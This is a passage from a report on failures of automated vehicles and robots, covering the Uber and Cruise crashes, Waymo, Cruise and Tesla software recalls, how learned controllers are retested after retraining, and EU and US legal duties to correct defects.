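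Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted system, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, whenever Uber's own software was driving. The companies feared that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. These results may be optimistic because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the system's stated upper limit for pedestrians.

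The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors.

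Uber could have anticipated such inattention. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Its cameras recorded whether they did, but managers seldom looked at the footage. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. According to Fortune, less than five months before the crash Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one, which removed the person most likely to notice the operator using her phone.

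### San Francisco, October 2023

In the Cruise collision, a manoeuvre meant to make a stopped car safer caused further injury. The main public account is a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for Cruise and General Motors, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A human driver struck a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped. It then started again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before stopping again.

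Cruise had designed the car to choose its response according to the type of collision. The software misclassified this one as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because a damaged car blocking a lane may cause another crash. The fallback worked as designed, but it relied on the wrong collision type and didn't confirm that the space under the car was clear.

According to Exponent, the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. The car made its final stop because it detected abnormal wheel motion, which it treated as a vehicle fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. A simple rule could have required the same of the car: if a person disappears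 from tracking close to the car around the time of an impact, the car stays where it is until someone has checked.

Remote staff had no chance to prevent the dragging. The car didn't need their approval to pull over, and at that top speed, the 20 feet would have taken only about 3.5 seconds, assuming even acceleration and braking. Immediately after the accident, the car contacted Cruise's assistance centre and sent a three-second, low-resolution video that showed the collision but not the pullover. The clip gave staff no reason to think that the woman was trapped under the car or that it had moved again.

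If the car had needed approval before moving again, the same clip might have been enough to keep it stopped. The recall that followed addressed how the software chose between pulling over and staying put. The problem extends beyond Cruise. Waymo says in its letter that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it, but doesn't explain how the cars rule out that somebody is underneath.

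### A die-casting plant, July 1984

Public investigations of industrial robot accidents are seldom this detailed. In November 2023, a robot that moved boxes of peppers in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting it. The press reported that the robot had apparently mistaken him for a box. That would make the case highly relevant to learned detectors, but the reports didn't include the sensor data needed to confirm it.

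An older case has a clearer official record, a December 1984 alert from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health on preventing injuries from robots. A robot in Michigan removed hot castings from a machine, dipped them in a tank and placed them in a trimming press. A 34-year-old operator entered its working area, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor. A colleague found him pinned between the back of the robot and a steel pole, and he died five days later.

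The worker had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Opening the gate in the safety rail cut the power, but he apparently got past the rail without using the gate. The institute recommended sensors to back up such barriers. It also recommended keeping people out of the space between robots and fixed objects, where they can be crushed, including posts installed as a safeguard to limit an arm's movement.

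### What failed in each case

| Case | The human's position | Information supplied | Monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | One person on the loop, with little supervision | No alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact | Discarded Herzberg's history when her classification changed | Waited one second, then planned only a gentle slowdown |
| San Francisco | Nobody had to approve the second movement | A three-second video that didn't show the dragging | Misclassified the impact and didn't track the woman | Pulled over when the car should have stayed still |
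| Die-casting plant | Nobody was in a position to stop the robot in time | Training and warnings, but apparently no alert when he entered | Could detect an open gate but not a person | The power cut depended on the gate |

A human in the loop would have been most useful in San Francisco, where the car had already stopped and a person could have taken a minute to decide. In Tempe, nobody could have approved each movement of a car travelling at 45 miles an hour. Uber needed an attentive operator who was alerted early, and a brake that didn't depend on her. In the die-casting plant, an approval screen would have helped only if it showed the man. A sensor that stopped the robot when he entered would have been more reliable.

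In both road accidents, the fallback relied on the software's interpretation of the scene, which was already wrong. Uber's emergency rule couldn't start until the software predicted a collision, and Cruise's pullover depended on the type of impact its software had identified. The independent Volvo system could have removed that dependence in Tempe, and a sensor under the car might have done so in San Francisco.

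### What investigators can't count

An investigation starts with an accident, so it can't show how often supervisors prevent one. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one of them, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator steered away and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but the event is listed as a crash. If there had been no parked car to hit, the intervention wouldn't have been listed.

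Fleet statistics don't isolate the supervisors' contribution either. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That result covers the whole operation, including remote staff, so it doesn't show how many crashes, if any, the staff prevented. Motional says that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss, but doesn't say how many remote assistance sessions there have been.

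Near misses are even less visible. The federal reporting order for automated vehicles covers crashes, so a car that stops a hand's width from a pedestrian may never appear in public records. Outsiders sometimes record such incidents, as in Austin, where the school district's bus cameras filmed Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Warehouses usually have no independent recordings, and their cameras belong to the company whose robot is involved.

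Even after a crash, investigators depend on what the company preserves and tells them. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but Cruise didn't clearly explain it to the regulators. A company could estimate what its supervisors prevent by replaying a random sample of interventions in simulation without the human's input, and reviewing a sample of uneventful trips for missed dangers. Waymo already uses recordings of real events to train its agents, but none of the seven replies to Markey includes such an estimate.

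## How a defect in a learned controller is repaired, and what recalls show

Once investigators know what a robot did, its manufacturer has to work out when else it would do the same. If the cause is a written rule, such as the one that delayed braking in Uber's test car, an engineer can rewrite it. A learned controller has no such rule to rewrite, so the engineer has to change its behaviour indirectly, then run the robot again to see what changed.

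The best public records of such repairs are US recall filings. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in a vehicle or its driving software reports the defect and the remedy to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A software recall seldom requires returning the car, because the company usually sends an update wirelessly.

### What counts as a defect when no line of code is wrong

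Every learned controller fails sometimes, and not every failure is a defect. Dropping one parcel in five hundred is an ordinary error for a robot arm, but closing its gripper on half the gloved hands it encounters is a safety-critical defect, because these failures share a recognisable situation and someone could lose a finger. The arm's average success rate would hardly show this defect. If a gloved hand is in the bin during one grasp in 10,000, the arm makes this mistake once in 20,000 grasps.

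A missing safeguard can also be a defect, even if the controller drives as well as its maker promised. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet's *Tesla Recalls More Than 2 Million Vehicles* (2023). The recall concerned Autosteer, which steers while the driver supervises. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes the defect as controls that may not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse. The remedy added controls to keep the driver attentive, but did not address how well the car steered.

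NHTSA began investigating in August 2021 after 11 incidents, and Tesla filed its report for that recall 28 months later. By then, AARP reported, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot, the wider system that includes Autosteer, was allegedly in use, and had focused on 322 of them. NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened a query, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the remedy was adequate.

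The query also covers driving in places Tesla didn't design the system for. This is another kind of defect, in which nothing stops a robot from working outside its operating domain. For example, a warehouse might move its robot arm to a dark loading bay where the cameras work poorly. A light sensor that keeps the arm from starting there would be cheaper and easier to check than retraining the controller on dark images.

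### Containing the danger and keeping the evidence

A company can contain a danger before it understands the cause. It can stop the robots, slow them, restrict where they work or roll them back to an earlier version of the software. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacked the defect, and it brings back any faults the newer version had fixed. Slowing the warehouse arm reduces the force of a collision and gives people more time to move away, but a slow gripper can still crush a finger.

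On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the company used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps that same day to restrict driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

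Cruise waited longer, pausing its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023. This was 24 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and two days after California suspended its permits to run driverless cars.

While the robots are stopped, someone has to save the camera images, the commands, the monitor's scores, any action by the operator and the exact weights the learned controller was using. Without those weights, engineers can't test the controller that failed. Many controllers also choose among possible actions at random, so the log should include the random numbers used. Otherwise, replaying the same images may produce a harmless motion.

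### From one failure to its class

Engineers usually try to reproduce a failure by feeding the recorded images back into the controller. This shows whether the controller still gives the dangerous command at that moment. It can't show what would have happened after a different command, because the arm would have moved differently and the next image would have changed. To find that out, engineers need a simulator or a real arm with a dummy hand.

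Some failures don't reappear on the first repetition. If the arm closes on a gloved hand in one case out of ten, the engineers need 29 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Reproducing the failure still doesn't establish which class of situations causes it. If the arm closed on a hand in a grey glove, in dim light, next to a white parcel, the cause might be the glove, the light, the parcel or some combination. Engineers can change one factor at a time, but then they miss faults that occur only when two factors are combined. Testing every combination of five factors, with three versions of each, takes 243 set-ups. Running each set-up 29 times takes more than 7,000 trials.

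A repair can easily be too narrow if it fixes only the recorded case. In March 2023 Cruise updated its software because the old version could mispredict how articulated vehicles move. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, Cruise stated that "this scenario would not recur" after the update. A company can support such a claim by replaying one crash, but the replay is weak evidence of how the software will handle other long vehicles or other turns.

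Waymo's difficulties with freeway construction show how hard it is to define the class of situations a repair must cover. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, updated 3,871 systems between 16 and 29 June, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

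The problem came back in the autumn. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company withdrew from freeways nationwide, and in November it recalled 4,488 vehicles with no software remedy ready.

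These events may not all have the same cause, but they all involve a closed road or lane, which a driver can recognise from a sign, a row of cones or a line of police cars. A car that has learned to respond to one of these clues may still miss another, so "closed to traffic" was probably a more useful class to test than "construction zone".

### Retraining, rules, limits and approval

A company that has identified the class of situations in which a learned controller fails can repair the controller, block its dangerous outputs, keep it out of those situations or require a person's input in them.

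| Repair | Main advantage | How it can fail | What needs new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Can correct the response in scenes nobody recorded | The controller learns only the new examples, or gets worse at something else | Everything the controller does |
| A rule that blocks unsafe outputs | An inspector can read it | The sensor misses the condition that triggers it | The rule, needless stops, and what the robot does once blocked |
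| A narrower operating domain | Can take effect the same day | The robot doesn't notice that it has left the domain | The boundary and its enforcement |
| More human approval | Brings in judgement the controller lacks | The person approves without looking, or the robot doesn't ask | The person, the screen and the robot's waiting state |

For the gloved hand, the warehouse could add a sensor that locks the gripper whenever anything warm is in the bin. The lock would work even if the controller misread the image, provided that the glove didn't hide the hand's warmth. But a badly chosen rule can cause harm, as Uber's one-second suppression of braking did. A rule that stops a robot too often can also be dangerous. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 systems because of unexpected braking, which could cause a vehicle following closely to hit the car, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall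 Report 24E-067*.

Narrowing the robot's domain is the easiest repair to understand, but the company loses whatever work the robot did in the part removed. This repair also requires someone to know in advance where the danger will be. Waymo can mark a planned road closure on its maps, but not a roadblock that the police set up five minutes ago.

Having a person approve every grasp would suit a short period of containment better than a permanent repair, because there is little evidence that people actually check each grasp when they have to approve hundreds an hour. In its June remedy, Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that have already entered a construction zone, which can help them get out but doesn't prevent them from driving in.

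These repairs work well together. The warehouse could stop the arm today, restart it tomorrow with a warmth sensor, and spend the next two months retraining the controller. The sensor will protect the hand even if the retraining fails, and will seldom have to act if it succeeds.

### What retraining can break

Engineers retrain a controller by adding examples of the right response and adjusting the weights until the controller reproduces them. Because the same weights serve many tasks, an adjustment that keeps the gripper off gloves may also change how it holds a bag. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces it, but only for abilities the old examples cover.

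The retraining method can also affect how much a controller forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for its own successful attempts. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the earlier abilities, both in language models and in a robot controller. Forgetting increased as the retrained model's behaviour on the new task moved further from the original's. Retraining on recorded human corrections is usually closer to the supervised method, so a company that does this has particular reason to check what else the controller has lost. However, the study measured success on tasks, and a controller could keep nearly all of its skills but lose a response that protects a person's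 hand.

Overall scores can hide such a loss. Suppose the old controller fails in 40 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails in 25. The new one may have fixed 30 failures and added 15 in scenes that the old one handled safely. A team that compares only the totals will miss those 15, so it has to compare the two versions scene by scene and look at how serious each new failure is.

It is just as uncertain whether retraining cures the original fault. If engineers photograph one grey glove 500 times, train on 400 of the pictures and test on the other 100, the controller may pass by recognising that particular glove. A better test uses gloves, rooms and people that were kept out of the training data. The mixed results of Rajaprakash and colleagues' failure detector suggest that even varied data may not be enough.

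Waymo's school-bus recall shows how an update can create a fault in working software. Its cars have long had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. When a car running this version had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the behaviour to the combination of the old features and the new prediction method. Both may have looked safe when tested separately.

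Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in these events. The company began updating the 3,067 affected systems on 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first event. The update stopped the cars from prioritising the bus's progress over staying still. Waymo's chronology lists no restriction on driving near schools in the meantime, although one would have been simple to define by place and hour. The Austin school district asked for such a restriction, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

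Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district recorded five more violations after Waymo reassured it about the software in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the update. But that delay can't explain the three or more incidents that school officials reported after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025), or another on 12 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating.

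In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, noting that most of the violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. The timing is weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems, because the violations were counted over about eight weeks before the remedy and nearly a year after it. The rate of violations may well have fallen. But the remedy clearly did not end them, and a car that passes fewer stopped buses than the average human driver can still have a defect. The later violations may also have other causes. In at least one, a remote worker had given the car incorrect information, and retraining the car would not prevent that.

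### How many clean trials a repair needs

Suppose the warehouse runs $n$ independent trials of the retrained arm with a gloved dummy hand, and the arm never closes on it. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that gives a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

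Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. A hundred clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%. If the arm fails once in the 3,000 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 630, and the team would have needed about 4,700 trials with only that one failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

The trials must be independent and representative. Three thousand frames from one video count as roughly one trial. Ordinary work is also a poor test, because only one grasp in 10,000 involves a gloved hand. Collecting 3,000 such cases would take 30 million grasps, or almost six years of non-stop work by one arm at 600 grasps an hour. Running 3,000 trials with a dummy hand, at one a minute, takes 50 hours.

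Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters with a hand may be too high. At 600 grasps an hour, the arm meets a gloved hand about once in 17 hours, so it would close on one about every 17,000 hours. A hundred arms working 6,000 hours a year would close on a hand about 36 times a year. To bring the rate below one in a million hours, the limit that performance level d sets for equipment faults, the controller would have to fail less than once in 60,000 encounters. Showing this would take 180,000 trials without a failure, which is a good reason to rely on a separate sensor to detect hands.

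Repairs to cars are harder to test because the dangerous situations are rarer. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that before its update, another collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show by driving alone that the new software was no worse. If its 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would take between ten months and almost nine years. Companies therefore have to stage the situation on a test track or in simulation, and argue that the staged version is realistic enough.

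Test results for a controller don't automatically apply after it is retrained. The 3,000 clean trials put a limit on the failure rate of the old weights, but retraining produces a different controller whose rate could be anything. The team can reduce retesting by running both versions on all its recorded scenes and concentrating new trials where their commands differ. This partly addresses an objection manufacturers may raise with some justification, that repeating every trial after a small monthly change would make updates impossible. But tiny differences in the commands can add up as the robot moves, and scenes nobody recorded remain untested. Results for the brakes, the scanner and an independent monitor still apply, as long as the new controller doesn't change the conditions under which those parts have to work.

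Repeated attempts at the final test also make a pass weaker evidence of safety. A controller that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 without a failure. If a team trains twenty such controllers and tests them in turn until one passes, it has a 64% chance of accepting one of them as safe. To avoid this, the team should choose the final version using other data and record every attempt at the final test.

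### Releasing the repair

Companies usually release a repair in stages, so that a new fault reaches few robots before anyone notices it. Cruise first installed its update on the test fleet that still had human supervisors, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Rare faults are hard to detect this way, however. Waymo knows of 12 citations from the school-bus fault in about seven weeks, across roughly 3,000 cars. If the company had first tried the August software on 1% of those cars, it could have expected about one citation a year.

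Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them within days. A manufacturer that sells its robots has less control over when they are updated. More than two years after the Autosteer recall, 23,728 of the recalled Teslas still lacked the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is only 1.2% of the total, but updating warehouse arms that their owners keep offline would probably take longer.

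BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counted the school-bus recall as Waymo's fourth in two years, and the company filed at least four more in 2026. Frequent recalls may reflect worse software or prompt reporting of faults, so the number alone is a poor basis for comparing manufacturers.

| Recall | Trigger | Vehicles or systems | Remedy | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
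| Cruise, November 2023 | Pedestrian dragged after a collision | 950 | New software for the response to a collision | 31 days from collision to filing | No return to driverless service before General Motors ended the robotaxi business |
| Tesla, December 2023 | Federal investigation of 11 incidents | 2,031,220 | More controls on driver attention | 28 months from investigation to filing | Query into the remedy, April 2024 |
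| Waymo, December 2025 | Cars passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update | 56 days from first known event to last update | Further violations; query in November 2026 |
| Waymo, May 2026 | One car driving into flood water | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Limits the same day, no final remedy at filing | Final remedy still to come at filing |
| Waymo, July 2026 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restrictions, then new software | 79 days from first event to last update | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
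| Waymo, November 2026 | Those eleven incidents | 4,488 | No freeway driving | No final remedy at filing | Too recent to judge |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Collision at a junction where police directed traffic | 4,488 | Software update | About six months from collision to last update | Too recent to judge |

In the last case, a car stopped for an officer, then moved off into a collision after other traffic blocked its view of him. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May 2026, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished the update on 6 November. The fault resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history whenever it reclassified her. Any company whose robots share space with people could test for this kind of fault by hiding a person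 or an instruction from the robot for a few seconds and checking that it still accounts for them.

The filings don't show whether the faulty part was learned. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in its reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones. Cruise entered "NR" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* and named only its collision detection subsystem. Waymo came closest to describing a learned part in the school-bus report, because developers commonly train neural networks to predict what other road users will do. But the priority its software gave to getting out of a bus's way could have been a written rule. The question hardly matters for Tesla, because the defect was in the controls on the driver. News reports on the two recalls of November 2026 mention only software.

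A regulator who reads that a company has "updated the software" can't tell whether an engineer changed one priority, which someone else could inspect, or retrained a network, which would call for new tests. Three more entries on the recall form would show whether the faulty component was trained, whether the remedy changed its weights, and which tests the company repeated afterwards.

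## Duties to correct defects in law and safety standards

The recalls in the previous section all fall under one US statute, which requires road vehicle manufacturers to report safety defects and remedy them free of charge. No comparable US law covers industrial robot makers. In the EU, the maker of a robot arm must correct it, but only once the maker has reason to believe that the arm does not comply with the rules.

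| Regime | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Remedies | Who checks the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer, importer, distributor | Reason to believe the machine doesn't conform | "Immediately" | Bring into conformity, withdraw, recall | National authority, if it investigates |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | The same, or awareness of a risk | "Immediately" | As above, or disable | National authority, if it investigates |
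| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious incident | 15 days to report, 10 after a death, 2 in some cases | Investigation and corrective action | National authority |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, sometimes others | Harm from a defective product | None for repair | Compensation only | Nobody |
| US vehicle safety law | Manufacturer | Safety defect or breach of a vehicle standard | 5 working days to report, 60 more to notify owners | Free repair, replacement or refund | NHTSA, if it investigates |
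| US consumer product law | Manufacturer, importer, distributor, retailer | Signs of a possibly hazardous defect | 24 hours to report | Repair, replacement or refund | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| US workplace law | Employer | Recognised hazard, or serious injury | 8 hours to report a death, 24 for some injuries | Make the workplace safe | OSHA |

### Manufacturers, importers and distributors of machinery

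If a manufacturer considers, or has reason to believe, that a machine it has sold doesn't conform to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, Article 10(9) requires the manufacturer to immediately bring the machine into conformity, withdraw it or recall it. If the machine also puts people at risk, the manufacturer must tell the authorities in every member state where it sold the machine, and describe the fault and the correction.

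Under the Regulation, a wireless update that fixes a fault is neither a recall, which retrieves machines from their users, nor a withdrawal, which keeps unsold machines from reaching buyers. In the United States, the same update would be the remedy in a recall, and the manufacturer's report would be public. The Regulation requires authorities to inform the public only if the company fails to act in time or the problem persists, so a European manufacturer can repair a dangerous controller without any public record of it.

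The Regulation doesn't define "immediately" in days or specify how much evidence amounts to a "reason to believe". One near miss with a gloved hand might be enough, or the manufacturer might first want to reproduce it. The manufacturer also has little obligation to look for problems, since it must test samples of machines already on the market and investigate the results only when it deems this appropriate to the risks.

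Importers have the same corrective duty as manufacturers, which matters most when the manufacturer is outside the EU and ignores a national authority. Distributors must make sure somebody takes the corrective action. A distributor can't retrain a robot arm's neural network, so in practice its options are to stop selling the arm, warn the authorities and press the manufacturer for an update.

For ten years, companies in the supply chain must be able to tell the authorities which other companies in the chain they bought a machine from or sold it to. The last dealer doesn't have to identify a warehouse that only uses a robot arm, because the warehouse isn't part of the chain. To find every affected arm, the manufacturer therefore needs the dealer's customer list or a live connection to the machines.

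The warehouse's own duty to correct defects comes from the EU's 2009 directive on work equipment, not from the Regulation. The directive requires employers to keep equipment safe throughout its working life and to have competent people inspect it after accidents or modifications.

If a national authority has sufficient reason to believe that a machine presents a risk, it must evaluate the machine and, if it finds a breach, order the company to correct the problem within a reasonable period. The company must then correct every affected machine it has sold in the EU. Since July 2023, these powers have also covered machines sold under the old directive, so an authority can act on a robot arm that is already in use. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

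A manufacturer that was allowed to certify a robot arm itself does not need outside approval to repair it. If a notified body has certified a learned safety component, the manufacturer must tell that body about changes that could affect conformity. An authority checking the repair can demand the source code if it needs it to assess compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language, "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and neural network weights do not meet that definition. The authority would have to rely on its broader power to demand all the information needed to demonstrate conformity, which should include test results.

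### When a software change makes the user a manufacturer

A warehouse that retrains its own arm may take over the manufacturer's duties. Under the Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
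- It makes one of two kinds of protection necessary: guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a change must assess the modified machine, declare on their sole responsibility that it conforms, and correct it if they later find that it doesn't. In an assembly of several machines, these duties cover only the machines whose safety the change affects. People who modify a machine for their own non-professional use are exempt.

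Suppose a warehouse retrains a robot arm on its own parcels, the manufacturer hadn't planned for this retraining, and the arm starts swinging into the aisle. The modification is substantial if the warehouse now needs a light curtain wired into the safety circuit, but not if the existing scanner already protects people in the aisle, even though the arm moves differently.

The definition suits changes to fences and brakes better than changes to neural networks. If the retraining makes the gripper close on gloved hands, one remedy is a warmth sensor that locks the gripper. The sensor is a protective device, and connecting it would probably mean changing the safety control system, so the retraining would count as a substantial modification. But the warehouse could argue that it needs no new device because it can remove the hazard by retraining the controller again. Whether the original retraining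 was substantial would then depend on the type of remedy, even though the danger to the worker is the same.

A manufacturer's own planned updates are not substantial modifications, but the updated arm must still conform, and the manufacturer must correct it if it doesn't. Dealers and importers have less freedom than users to modify a product, because they become manufacturers if the change might affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new guard. A dealer that retrains arms for its customers should therefore expect to take on the manufacturer's duties.

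The AI Act has a different test for substantial changes, which will apply to a hospital that retrains a surgical robot. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This test suits learned controllers better because it doesn't depend on whether the change requires additional hardware.

### Surgical robots and other robots still under the AI Act

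Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. *Article 20*, a European Commission page with the Act's current text, requires the provider of a non-conforming high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Disabling is often the quickest way to contain a fault in a connected robot. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If it learns that the system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem.

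*Article 72* should help providers find such problems before an accident. It requires a provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. For a surgical robot, this could mean tracking how often surgeons override a movement and in which kinds of operation, because an overall success rate would not be enough.

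Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the provider can combine this with monitoring it already does under certain product laws. Makers of surgical robots already have to monitor their devices under medical device law, so they may need to add the AI data to an existing system instead of building a second one. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendment requires only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

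Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include death and serious harm to a person. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that an AI system can lead to the harm directly or indirectly. A robot that shows its operator a clear path when a person is in the way could therefore cause a reportable incident, even though the operator ordered it to move.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and always within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and the authority must take appropriate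 measures within seven days of receiving the report.

The time limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This could mean that a provider's time starts when its customer learns of an accident. If the customer took 12 days to tell the provider, the provider would have three days left.

During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. Retraining the only copy of a learned controller could affect those findings, so the provider should inform the authorities and work on a duplicate. The rule doesn't stop the provider from switching off the other robots in the meantime.

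Article 73 mostly does not cover injuries from surgical robots, because for medical devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries under medical device law, which has similar 15-, 10- and 2-day limits. Article 73 would apply more fully to a robot whose AI is a safety component in running a water or electricity supply. For most robots that can injure people, it matters mainly as a model for the machinery rules that the Commission has to write.

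The European Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025, according to its *AI Act* (2025), and does not appear to have finished it. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. Such warnings are especially useful for learned controllers, because one accident may reveal a fault that thousands of identical copies share.

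artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting duty applies. In practice it has little to apply to yet. In slides that the Council of the European Union published on the original proposal, the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until the Act's classification rules apply. Those rules start together with Article 20, in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

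### What the 2026 amendment leaves out

When the European Union moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach, it told the Commission to write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into machinery law. It also listed Article 17, on quality management, and Article 19, on logs, but not Article 20. The Machinery Regulation's own duties cover much of what Article 20 requires:

| Duty in Article 20 | Machinery Regulation |
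|---|---|
| Bring into conformity, withdraw or recall | The same duty, in Article 10(9) |
| Disable the system | Not mentioned, though an authority can order measures that eliminate the hazard |
| Inform distributors | Only about sample tests, complaints and recalls |
| Inform the organisation using the system | No express duty |
| Investigate the causes of a risk | Only as a follow-up to sample tests |
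| Inform the authorities | The same duty, if the machine doesn't conform |
| Inform the notified body | The authority does this if it finds a breach |

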